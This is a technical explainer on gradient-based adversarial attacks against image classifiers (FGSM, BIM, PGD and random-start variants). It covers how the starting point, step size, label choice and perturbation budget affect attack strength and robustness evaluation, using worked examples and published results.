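# How starting point, gradient direction and label choice affect iterative and single-step adversarial attacks

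## What do single-step and iterative attacks compute?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the standard case, a person would hardly notice the change to a photograph, but the classifier puts it in a different category. Adversarial attacks are procedures for finding such changes. The most common ones use the model's gradient, which describes how the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. A single-step attack computes the gradient once and takes one large step, while an iterative attack takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Both require a starting point, a rule that turns the gradient into a direction, and a class label for which to compute the gradient. These choices can determine whether an attack on a given image succeeds.

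### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier takes an image x as a list of pixel values and computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

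The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For an image x with label y it is

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3.

Training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL(x, y). This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, and a positive entry means that slightly increasing that value would increase the loss. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes all the entries in a single backward pass, so these attacks take little compute.

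### What the attacker may change and know

The attack is a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, with x + δ still a valid image.

Here δ is the perturbation, ε is the perturbation budget, and the choice of norm ‖δ‖ determines what counts as small. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Most digital images store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software often rescales to between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets every value move by up to 8 levels at once, so a value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. Under an ℓ2 budget, a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞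 and 0.5 in ℓ2 for the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, well over the ℓ2 budget.

The budget is one part of a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Basic gradient attacks assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can run backpropagation through it. Few real attackers have this much access, but the US standards institute NIST (2025) gives worst-case testing as the main reason for studying white-box attacks. Carlini's group add that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

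### One step or many

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as part of an argument that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too linearly. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. For a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the output by εmn. This increase grows with the number of inputs, and images have many, so it can be large even though no input moves by more than ε.

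FGSM applies the same reasoning to the loss. Close to x, the loss is approximately L(x, y) plus the sum of each gradient entry multiplied by the corresponding entry of δ. Under an ℓ∞ constraint each entry of δ can vary independently between −ε and +ε, so the sum is largest when every entry uses the whole budget and takes the sign of its gradient entry:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The sign function returns +1, −1 or 0 and discards the magnitudes. Under an ℓ2 constraint, the same argument gives ε · g / ‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient; the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as the "Fast Gradient L2" method. FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly for logistic regression, but for a deep network it is only as good as the linear approximation, which tends to hold over short distances.

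The basic iterative method (BIM) renews the approximation as it goes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, proposed it in a study of whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after printing and photographing (many do). It starts at the clean image and repeats a small FGSM step of size α:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

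Clip works on each value separately. It resets any value more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value, and any value outside the range from 0 to 255 to the nearest end of that range. Kurakin's team changed each value by one level per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. When ε is 8, this gives 10 steps, slightly more than the 8 needed to reach the edge of the allowed region.

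Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, usually begins at a random point:

x₀ = x + η, with η drawn uniformly from the allowed region,  xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

Π denotes projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, projection is the same as clipping. For an ℓ2 budget, projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer, and a separate clip keeps the pixel values valid. The "descent" in projected gradient descent (PGD) comes from treating the attack as minimising the negative loss. Carlini and colleagues consider BIM and PGD nearly identical apart from the random start. The names are used loosely, and *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch,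 runs "PGD" without the random start.

All three methods fit one template, in which the letters A, B and C mark the places where the designer has a choice:

x₀ = A,  xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · B(∇ₓL(xₜ, C)) ).

| Attack | A: starting point | B: step direction | C: label | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | clean image | sign of the gradient | true label | one, of size ε |
| BIM | clean image | sign of the gradient | true label | several, of size α |
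| PGD | random point | sign of the gradient | true label | several, of size α |

### Two steps of PGD by hand

Suppose an image has three pixel values, (100, 200, 252), and the attack has a budget of 8 and a step size of 6. The step size is larger than usual so that the example needs only two steps. The first value can range from 92 to 108, the second from 192 to 208, and the third from 244 to 255, because 255 is the maximum pixel value.

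Suppose that the classifier has two classes, and let s be the logit of the wrong class minus the logit of the right one. The classifier errs once s rises above zero. Writing u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the changes to the three values, let

s = −0.5 + 0.02u₁ − 0.05u₂ + 0.03u₃ + 0.01u₁u₂.

The cross-entropy loss here is log(1 + eˢ), which increases with s, so its gradient has the same signs as the gradient of s. The gradient of s is (0.02 + 0.01u₂, −0.05 + 0.01u₁, 0.03). In this example, the random start shifts the values by −3, −1 and +1.

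| Stage | Pixel values | Signs of the gradient there | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (100, 200, 252) | (+, −, +) | −0.50 |
| Random start | (97, 199, 253) | (+, −, +) | −0.45 |
| Step 1, before projection | (103, 193, 259) | | |
| Step 1, after projection | (103, 193, 255) | (−, −, +) | −0.21 |
| Step 2, before projection | (97, 187, 261) | | |
| Step 2, after projection | (97, 192, 255) | | +0.17 |

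After the second step, s is positive and the attack has succeeded. FGSM fails on the same image. It moves straight to (108, 192, 255), where s is −0.49, hardly better than at the start. Because of the product term, the first value should also decrease once the second has fallen by more than 2 levels, but an attack that uses a single gradient can't adjust for this.

BIM with the same step size also fails. It moves from the clean image to (106, 194, 255), then to (100, 200, 255), and keeps alternating between these two points. With a step size of 1, it avoids this cycle and succeeds at the seventh step. The example is contrived, but it shows that the starting point and the step size can each determine whether an attack succeeds, even with the same model and budget.

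### Which label the loss refers to

The formulas so far describe untargeted attacks, which raise the loss for the correct label and accept any wrong answer. A targeted attack picks a wrong class c and lowers the loss for that class, so the sign of the step changes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the single-step version as

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, c)),

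and the iterative version follows by making the same change in BIM or PGD. With only two classes the distinction disappears, since making one class less probable makes the other more so. With a thousand classes, the two gradients can point in quite different directions.

An untargeted attack can use the true label or the predicted label, which is the class to which the model gives the highest probability on the clean image. The two labels are the same when the model classifies the clean image correctly. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) recommends the predicted label for testing single-step attacks, because a model trained on perturbations made with the true label can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

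A targeted attack has more labels to choose from. A random label is a class drawn by chance. The least likely class is the one with the lowest probability on the clean image. Kurakin's team introduced it for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, many of them similar, so an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. The least likely class usually has little in common with the true one, so a successful attack causes a more striking mistake. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) defines the most confusing class as the wrong class with the highest probability. Intuitively, this class should be the nearest to reach, but there may be an adversarial example within the perturbation budget for another class and none for this one.

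### Robust accuracy and the strength of the attack

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the allowed region. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers run an attack and report the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. The figure is also an average over a test set, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that it gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

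Restarting PGD from new random points can tighten the bound. The attacker keeps the most damaging result for each image, so an image counts as robust only if every run fails. Computation grows in proportion to the number of restarts, so twenty restarts of a 40-step attack require 800 gradients per image.

Attacks also serve as a defence. In adversarial training, the model learns from perturbed inputs that an attack generates anew as training proceeds. Mądry and colleagues write this as a problem with two levels:

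minimise over θ the average of ( max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ),

where θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximisation is the attack itself, so every choice about the attack is also a choice about what the model learns to resist. Goodfellow's group had already trained a network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images of handwritten digits, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with an iterative attack costs more. With T attack steps, each batch of images needs T + 1 forward and backward passes instead of one, according to the textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), *Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

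A network's reported accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. At a budget of 8 levels, one network that Mądry's team trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Current work on defences still reports results in this way. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives results for FGSM and for PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and treats a fall in accuracy with more steps as the expected pattern.

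Some gaps are much larger than ten points. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) compared the loss an attack achieves with the true worst-case loss and called the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A model can score well because few adversarial examples exist or because the attack misses them, and we cannot tell which from the score alone. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them, had 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the original type of evaluation but less than 10% under a stronger attack. The accuracy of a denoising defence for ImageNet fell from 75% to zero. In the same year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) described successful attacks on seven defences, out of nine from a single conference according to Mucsányi and co-authors. Most of the seven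 had interfered with the gradients that attacks follow without removing the adversarial examples.

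## How does the perturbation budget decide whether one step is enough?

FGSM uses the gradient at the clean image to choose a point that may differ from it by the full budget ε in every pixel value. This choice is less reliable when the gradient changes a lot over that distance, and a larger budget leaves more room for change. If the budget is small enough, one step finds the worst perturbation and the starting point makes no difference. With a larger budget, one step can fail to find the worst perturbation, and iterative attacks can reach different points depending on where they start.

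### When the loss is linear

Write g for the gradient at the clean image, and suppose that the loss is exactly linear throughout the allowed region:

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, FGSM makes every term as large as possible, namely ε|gᵢ|. Adding these up gives

max L(x + δ) = L(x) + ε‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The allowed region is a cube with the clean image at its centre, and the best perturbation is the corner that FGSM picks. No number of further steps can improve on it.

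For example, if the 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image have an average magnitude of 0.01, a budget of 8/255 raises the loss by about 0.96. This lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.34.

The starting point doesn't matter either, because a linear loss has the same gradient everywhere. Every PGD step uses the same gradient signs, so PGD reaches the same corner from any start if its steps add up to enough movement. A pixel value that starts at −ε and should end at +ε must move 2ε.

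### What curvature adds

The next term of the Taylor expansion describes how the loss bends:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry Hᵢⱼ gives the rate at which the gradient for pixel value i changes as pixel value j moves. For the FGSM perturbation δ = εs, with s = sign(g), the linear part of the change in loss is ε‖g‖₁ and the second-order part is ½ε² sᵀHs. Their ratio is

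ε · sᵀHs / (2‖g‖₁).

Doubling the budget ε doubles the linear part and quadruples the second-order part, so the second-order part becomes twice as large relative to the linear part. For a given model and image, the gradient g and the Hessian H are fixed, so ε determines how much H matters.

The same approximation gives a critical budget below which curvature does not change the best perturbation. At a perturbation δ, the gradient for pixel value i is gᵢ + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ, and the sum is at most ε Σⱼ|Hᵢⱼ| in size. If this bound is smaller than |gᵢ| for every i, no gradient entry changes sign anywhere in the region, so each pixel value has one best direction regardless of the others. FGSM is then still optimal and every starting point still leads to the same corner, even though the loss is no longer linear. The critical budget is therefore the smallest value of |gᵢ| / Σⱼ|Hᵢⱼ| over all pixel values.

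In the three-pixel example above, this ratio is 0.02/0.01 = 2 levels for the first value and 0.05/0.01 = 5 levels for the second, and the third has no curvature, so the critical budget is 2. With ε = 2, FGSM raises s, the margin of the wrong class, from −0.50 to −0.34, and no other perturbation does better. With ε = 8, FGSM raises s only to −0.49, while the best corner, (92, 192, 255), raises it to +0.47.

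The condition is sufficient but stricter than is usually necessary. Some of the thousands of gradient entries will be close to zero and change sign at almost any budget, but the corresponding pixel values contribute little to the gain.

### A loss with two ends

One dimension is enough to show why the starting point begins to matter above the critical budget. Take a single input value with the loss

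L(δ) = gδ + ½hδ², where g = 1 and h = 4,

so that L(δ) = δ + 2δ² and the clean input has a loss of 0. The slope is 1 + 4δ. It is zero at δ = −g/h = −0.25, the bottom of a valley, and an attack that follows the gradient climbs away from that point on whichever side it starts.

For any ε up to 0.25, the allowed region lies on the right-hand side of the valley, and the attack climbs to the better end, +ε, from every start. (At exactly 0.25, the bottom of the valley is the left edge of the region, which a random start has zero probability of hitting.) With ε = 0.5, the region runs from −0.5 to +0.5. The attack climbs to the left end, where the loss is 0, from starts between −0.5 and −0.25, and to the right end, where the loss is 1, from the rest. A quarter of uniform random starts therefore lead to a loss no higher than that of the clean input. In general, the share of starts that lead to the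 worse end is ½(1 − g/(hε)), which approaches one half as the budget grows.

| Budget ε | Loss at the better end (+ε) | Loss at the worse end (−ε) | Random starts that climb to the worse end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 43.75% |

The clean start succeeds at every budget in the table. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so both FGSM and BIM move right, and the loss at the right end is always 2gε higher than at the left. A single random start can therefore be worse than no random start, and a single step can still succeed at a budget far above the critical one. With more than one input value, the clean start no longer guarantees success, as the three-pixel example shows, because the best direction for one value can depend on where another has moved.

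### Why a longer step can do worse

Now let the curvature be negative, with g = 1 and h = −4. The loss is δ − 2δ², which rises to a peak of 0.125 at δ = 0.25 and then falls. The critical budget is still 0.25, but the problem beyond it is now that FGSM overshoots the peak, because it always moves by the full ε. With ε = 0.5 it lands at a loss of 0, the same as the clean input. With ε = 1 it lands at −1, which means the attack has made the classifier more confident in the right answer. An iterative attack with steps of 0.1 goes to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and then alternates between 0.3 and 0.2, where the loss is 0.12. It stays close to the peak because it doesn't have to use the whole budget.

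This kind of overshooting shows up in published results as measured robust accuracy that rises with ε. A model's true robust accuracy can never rise with ε, because the allowed region for a large budget contains the region for any smaller one. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack has missed adversarial examples that it could have reached with a shorter step.

Kurakin and colleagues measured the accuracy of an undefended Inception v3 classifier on ImageNet at four perturbation budgets. Its accuracy on clean images was about 78%. The targeted attacks in the table use the least likely class as their target.

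| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, true label (BIM) | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

An eightfold increase in the budget barely strengthens the single-step attack, and accuracy under attack rises by 2.3 points between ε = 8 and ε = 16. With 50,000 validation images, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so this rise is unlikely to be chance. In a deeper version of the network, accuracy also rises over the same interval, from 30.0% to 31.6%. The iterative attack on the same class reduces accuracy almost to zero. The gap between the two attacks grows from 7.5 points at ε = 2 to 28.8 points at ε = 16.

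Some of that growth reflects the design of the experiment, because Kurakin's team gave the iterative attack more steps at larger budgets, from two or three at ε = 2 to twenty at ε = 16. The choice of label also matters a great deal. BIM, which uses the true label, still leaves accuracy at 25.9% at the largest budget. FGSM left between 40.7% and 36.7% over the same four budgets, on an undefended network at an earlier point in its training. With the true label, recomputing the gradient therefore lowered accuracy by roughly ten more points at every budget, and the gap hardly grew. The series is good evidence that a single step can make poor use of a large budget, but it does not isolate how ε affects the benefit of extra steps.

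Where does the negative curvature come from? Not from the cross-entropy loss, which is convex in the logits. If the logits were linear functions of the pixel values, the loss would curve upwards along every line through the image, and a full FGSM step would always gain at least the predicted ε‖g‖₁. There could still be several competing corners, but no overshooting. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, also show that the upward curvature has a ceiling. If z is the vector of logits for the clean image and z′ the vector for the perturbed one, then

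L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z)ᵀ∇L(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖².

The curvature that makes a long step fail must therefore come from the network's own bends between the pixels and the logits.

An extreme case occurs in networks that have undergone catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to iterative attacks during training on single-step ones. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) moved such a network's test images different distances forwards and backwards along the FGSM direction. In the forward direction, accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but remained unexpectedly high at 6/255. In the backward direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. An attacker who tried only the 6/255 forward step would wrongly conclude that the network was robust, because a forward step of 2/255 sharply reduces its accuracy.

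One remedy is to estimate where the peak lies. Along the FGSM direction, the initial slope of the loss is ‖g‖₁. Suppose the attack takes a trial step of length α₀, finds a new gradient g′, and computes

v = sign(g)ᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁,

the fraction of the slope that remains. If the loss is quadratic along this line, the slope falls at a constant rate and reaches zero at a distance of α₀/(1 − v). In the one-dimensional example with h = −4, a trial step of 0.1 reduces the slope from 1 to 0.6, and the formula gives 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, exactly the peak. When v is 1 or more, the slope has not fallen at all and the longest permitted step is the best one. Teymourian's team use this formula to set the step size for adversarial training, with a running average of v and an upper limit on the step. Their aim is cheap training and not the strongest possible attack, and an average over many images cannot locate the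 peak for any particular one.

### How linear are trained networks?

A better step length only helps if the FGSM direction is still roughly right. Mądry and colleagues remark that at smaller budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find adversarial examples close to those of PGD. They also report that the perturbations PGD finds correlate less with the clean gradient as ε increases. Some even have a negative inner product with it, so they raise the loss even though the linear approximation predicts a decrease. In the valley example, moving to the left end at ε = 1 goes against the clean gradient but still raises the loss by 1. FGSM cannot find these perturbations at any step length, because its perturbation's inner product with the gradient is always ε‖g‖₁, which is positive.

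The Mądry team's remarks give no threshold for a "smaller" budget. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, introduced a measure that makes the question more precise:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − gᵀδ |.

This is the largest error that the linear approximation makes anywhere in the allowed region. It can only grow with ε, and for a purely quadratic loss it grows with ε². Qin's team use it to bound the damage from any perturbation:

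| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | gᵀδ | + γ(ε, x).

The proof adds and subtracts gᵀδ on the left-hand side and applies the triangle inequality. The loss FGSM reaches is also within 2γ of the true maximum, because the loss at the FGSM point is at least L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − γ and the loss at any other allowed point is at most L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ.

Qin and colleagues measured γ at a fixed budget of 8/255 for wide residual networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps. γ was on the order of 10 for networks trained with one or two steps and on the order of 0.1 for those trained with four or more. A γ of 0.1 guarantees that FGSM comes within 0.2 of the highest loss in the region, but the guarantee is too loose to be useful when γ is 10, since a loss of 10 already means that the correct class has a probability of about 0.00005. Under a strong attack that tried every wrong class in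 turn, the networks trained with one or two steps had 0% accuracy, and those trained with four, eight or sixteen had about 46%.

The same budget can therefore be small for one network and very large for another, so a figure such as 8/255 is not enough to determine whether a single step is adequate. γ is also hard to compute exactly because it requires maximising over the region. Qin's team used 50 steps of a gradient-based search, so their reported value is a lower bound on the true γ. If a network's gradients make attacks less effective, they could also make this measurement less accurate.

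If linearity makes weak attacks sufficient, training a network to be more linear should reduce the difference between weak and strong attacks. Qin and colleagues tested this by adding γ to the training loss. As they strengthened the attack, their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 53.3% to 51.1%, while an ordinary adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 54.4% to 48.8%. This supports the explanation, but the stronger attacks differed in target labels and number of restarts as well as number of steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra steps.

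Adversarial training appears to straighten the loss on larger images as well. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compared networks on 10,000 ImageNet images using a different measure, the squared deviation of the loss from a straight line between two random points in an image's neighbourhood. This error was about 100 times smaller for the robust networks than for a naturally trained one, so the deviations themselves were roughly ten times smaller. However, random points may miss the directions in which the loss bends most, which are the directions an attack searches for.

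You and Lee measure curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If no eigenvalue exceeds λ in absolute value, the second-order term for a perturbation of ℓ2 length r is at most ½λr². A full FGSM step at 8/255 has a squared ℓ2 length of about 3 on CIFAR-10, so each unit of λ can move the loss up to 1.5 away from the linear prediction. Doubling the budget raises this limit to 6. Networks trained with their quadratic bound in place of the usual adversarial loss generally had smaller eigenvalues.

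The most direct recent comparison across budgets is by Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*. They took a Swin transformer, an image classifier already adversarially trained on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, and retrained only its final layer on the Caltech256 photographs. They then generated FGSM and 7-step PGD perturbations for the same test images at different budgets. As ε grew, the two sets of perturbations became less similar in direction, as measured by cosine similarity, and the single-step attack became weaker relative to the iterative one, as measured by the ratio of FGSM loss to PGD loss. However, Zhao and Bagchi trained a separate final layer for each budget, so the model changed along with ε.

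Their training results follow the same trend. The table gives each retrained network's accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack at the budget used in training.

| Budget (out of 255) | Trained with PGD | Trained with FGSM | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 71.4% | 71.3% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 53.4% | 52.3% | 1.1 |
| 16 | 31.1% | 27.2% | 3.8 |
| 24 | 17.8% | 11.9% | 5.9 |
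| 32 | 10.9% | 5.0% | 5.9 |

None of these FGSM-trained networks suffered catastrophic overfitting, so Zhao and Bagchi attribute the difference to the weaker attack. One step worked as well as seven up to the original training budget and slightly worse at twice that budget. At 32/255, the FGSM-trained network had less than half the robust accuracy of the network trained with seven steps. On Kurakin's undefended network, by contrast, the single-step and iterative attacks targeting the least likely class already differed by 7.5 points at ε = 2. The experiments are too different to compare the numbers directly, but we would expect this contrast from the measurements of linearity.

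### When an iterative attack leaves budget unused

The step size can reverse the usual ranking of the attacks. An attack that takes K steps of size α can move each value by at most Kα. If Kα is less than ε, the attack cannot reach part of the allowed region, however accurate the gradients are.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that the iterative attack PGD looked weaker than single-step FGSM in tests on security data, where the inputs are tables of features instead of images. They attacked a small neural network at budgets from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations per feature and averaged its accuracy over that range. On a dataset of phishing web addresses, the average was 0.610 under FGSM and 0.725 under PGD. On a network-intrusion dataset, it was 0.692 under FGSM and 0.733 under PGD. Their PGD took 10 steps of 0.01, so from the clean input it could move a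 feature by at most 0.10, and six of the ten budgets were larger than that. FGSM used the whole budget every time. After varying the step size, Rajhans and Khawarev concluded that it was responsible for PGD's weaker results.

Even when the steps add up to exactly ε, PGD can fall short of the edge of the allowed region. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers for financial images, ran PGD for 10 steps of ε/10 from the clean input. On a linear loss, this ends at the same corner as FGSM, so the extra steps are unnecessary. On a curved loss, some gradient entries change sign along the way, and each step backwards cancels a step forwards. A pixel value that moves forwards eight times and backwards twice ends at 0.6ε. If the signs were as random as coin flips, the typical distance would be only about 0.3ε. The schedule therefore tends to fall short on curved losses,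 where extra steps could help.

An attack can correct a step in the wrong direction if its steps cover enough extra distance. At ε = 8, Kurakin's team allowed two extra steps, so a value could take one wrong step and still reach the edge. Larger steps also leave more room for correction, but steps that are too large can make an attack jump back and forth, as BIM did in the three-pixel example.

A random start requires even more distance, because some pixel values begin on the wrong side of the clean image. The Mądry team's 7-step PGD attack used steps of 2 levels at ε = 8, so a value could move at most 14 levels in a region 16 levels wide. Even with constant gradient signs, one value in eight starts too far from the end of the region that most increases the loss to reach it. Those values stop at most 2 levels short, so the missing distance probably explains little of the four-point drop in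 accuracy between 7 and 20 steps.

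## Does a random start help or hurt a single-step attack?

An iterative attack can make up for a bad starting point with its later steps, but a single-step attack cannot. With a random start, a single-step attack computes its only gradient away from the clean image and uses part of its perturbation budget on noise. In published tests, a random start made the attack stronger on ImageNet classifiers and weaker on several CIFAR-10 classifiers. The best explanation is that the noise always uses up some of the budget, so a random start helps only if the gradient at the clean image is misleading.

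### Two kinds of random start

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, proposed an attack called R+FGSM, which takes a random step of size α and then a gradient step with the rest of the budget:

x′ = x + α · sign(z),  x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(x′, y)).

Here z is a vector of normally distributed random numbers, so sign(z) is +1 or −1 with equal probability for each pixel value. The two steps add up to at most ε, so the attack needs projection only to keep pixel values valid. On ImageNet, Tramèr's team set α to ε/2.

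The other common version starts at a uniformly random point in the allowed region, as PGD does, and then takes one long step:

x′ = x + η,  x″ = Π( x′ + cε · sign(∇ₓL(x′, y)) ).

Each entry of η lies between −ε and +ε, and c sets the length of the gradient step. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used this attack for adversarial training with c equal to 1, 1.25 and 2. They described the random start in R+FGSM as more restricted. The library *Torchattacks* (2020) lists this attack and R+FGSM separately.

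### The cost on a linear loss

On a linear loss, FGSM is already optimal because it moves every pixel value by the full ε in the best direction. A random start therefore cannot improve the attack and may leave some pixel values changed by less than ε.

In R+FGSM with α = ε/2, the random step moves about half of the values in the right direction, and the gradient step takes these to the full ε. The random step moves the other half in the wrong direction, and the gradient step returns them to their starting point. On average, the attack therefore keeps half of FGSM's gain, or a fraction 1 − α/ε for other values of α.

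For a uniform start with c = 1, half of the values start on the wrong side of the clean image, between −ε and 0. A step of ε takes them to somewhere between 0 and ε, or ε/2 on average. The other half start on the right side, and projection stops them at ε. The average is

½ · ½ε + ½ · ε = ¾ε,

so the attack keeps three quarters of FGSM's gain. For any c between 0 and 2, the same calculation gives c − c²/4.

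Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, calculated how a uniform start affects the length of the perturbation. With d pixel values, the mean squared ℓ2 length is

dε² · (1/3 + c²/2 − c³/6).

The FGSM perturbation has squared length dε², so the perturbation after a uniform start is shorter than FGSM's on average unless c is 2. The table combines the two calculations.

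| Attack | Share of FGSM's gain on a linear loss | Typical ℓ2 length compared with FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform start, step of ε | 75% | 82% |
| Uniform start, step of 1.25ε | 86% | 89% |
| Uniform start, step of 2ε | 100% | 100% |
| R+FGSM with α = ε/2 | 50% | 71% |

These shares are averages over the noise, but with 3,072 gradient entries of similar size, they typically vary by less than one percentage point from one draw to the next. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, where FGSM lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.34, a uniform start with a step of ε lowers it to 0.44. R+FGSM lowers it only to 0.56, which is more than half, so the classifier is still right.

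A step of 2ε takes every value to the edge of the allowed region from any starting point. The result is the same as computing the gradient at a random point and then applying a full FGSM step to the clean image, so an attacker can look for a better gradient without giving up any of the perturbation budget. The tests described below used shorter steps, so their results combine the effect of a new gradient with the effect of lost budget.

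A shorter perturbation can also be an advantage if the loss curves downwards. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took FGSM perturbations for CIFAR-10 images and set varying fractions of their entries to zero, which shortens a perturbation without changing its largest entry. The linear approximation was more accurate for the shorter perturbations, on both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network. Neither attack succeeds in the three-pixel example above, but the random start of (−3, −1, +1) followed by one step of 8 raises s, the margin of the wrong class, to −0.31, while FGSM raises it only to −0.49. Both attacks use the same gradient signs, but with the random start the first pixel rises by 5 instead of 8, and the smaller increase works better here.

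### ImageNet classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues tested the random step on five ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 16/256 and the least likely class as the target. The table gives the share of 10,000 test images that each classifier got wrong, so a higher number means a stronger attack.

| Classifier | One gradient step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
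| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step made the attack stronger on all five, although on a linear loss it would have halved the gain. The largest increase was on the adversarially trained Inception v3, which Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single-step attacks. This network gets 22.0% of clean images wrong, so the ordinary single-step attack added only 4.6 points, while the attack with the random step added 42.8. (The random step has a drawback for attackers without access to the model, because the resulting images are less likely to fool other networks.)

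On the same network, a random step followed by a gradient step also beat two gradient steps, by 6.5 points. The two attacks differ only in their first step, and Tramèr's team concluded that the gradients close to the clean image were worse than random directions. On the other adversarially trained network, however, two gradient steps were better by 4.1 points.

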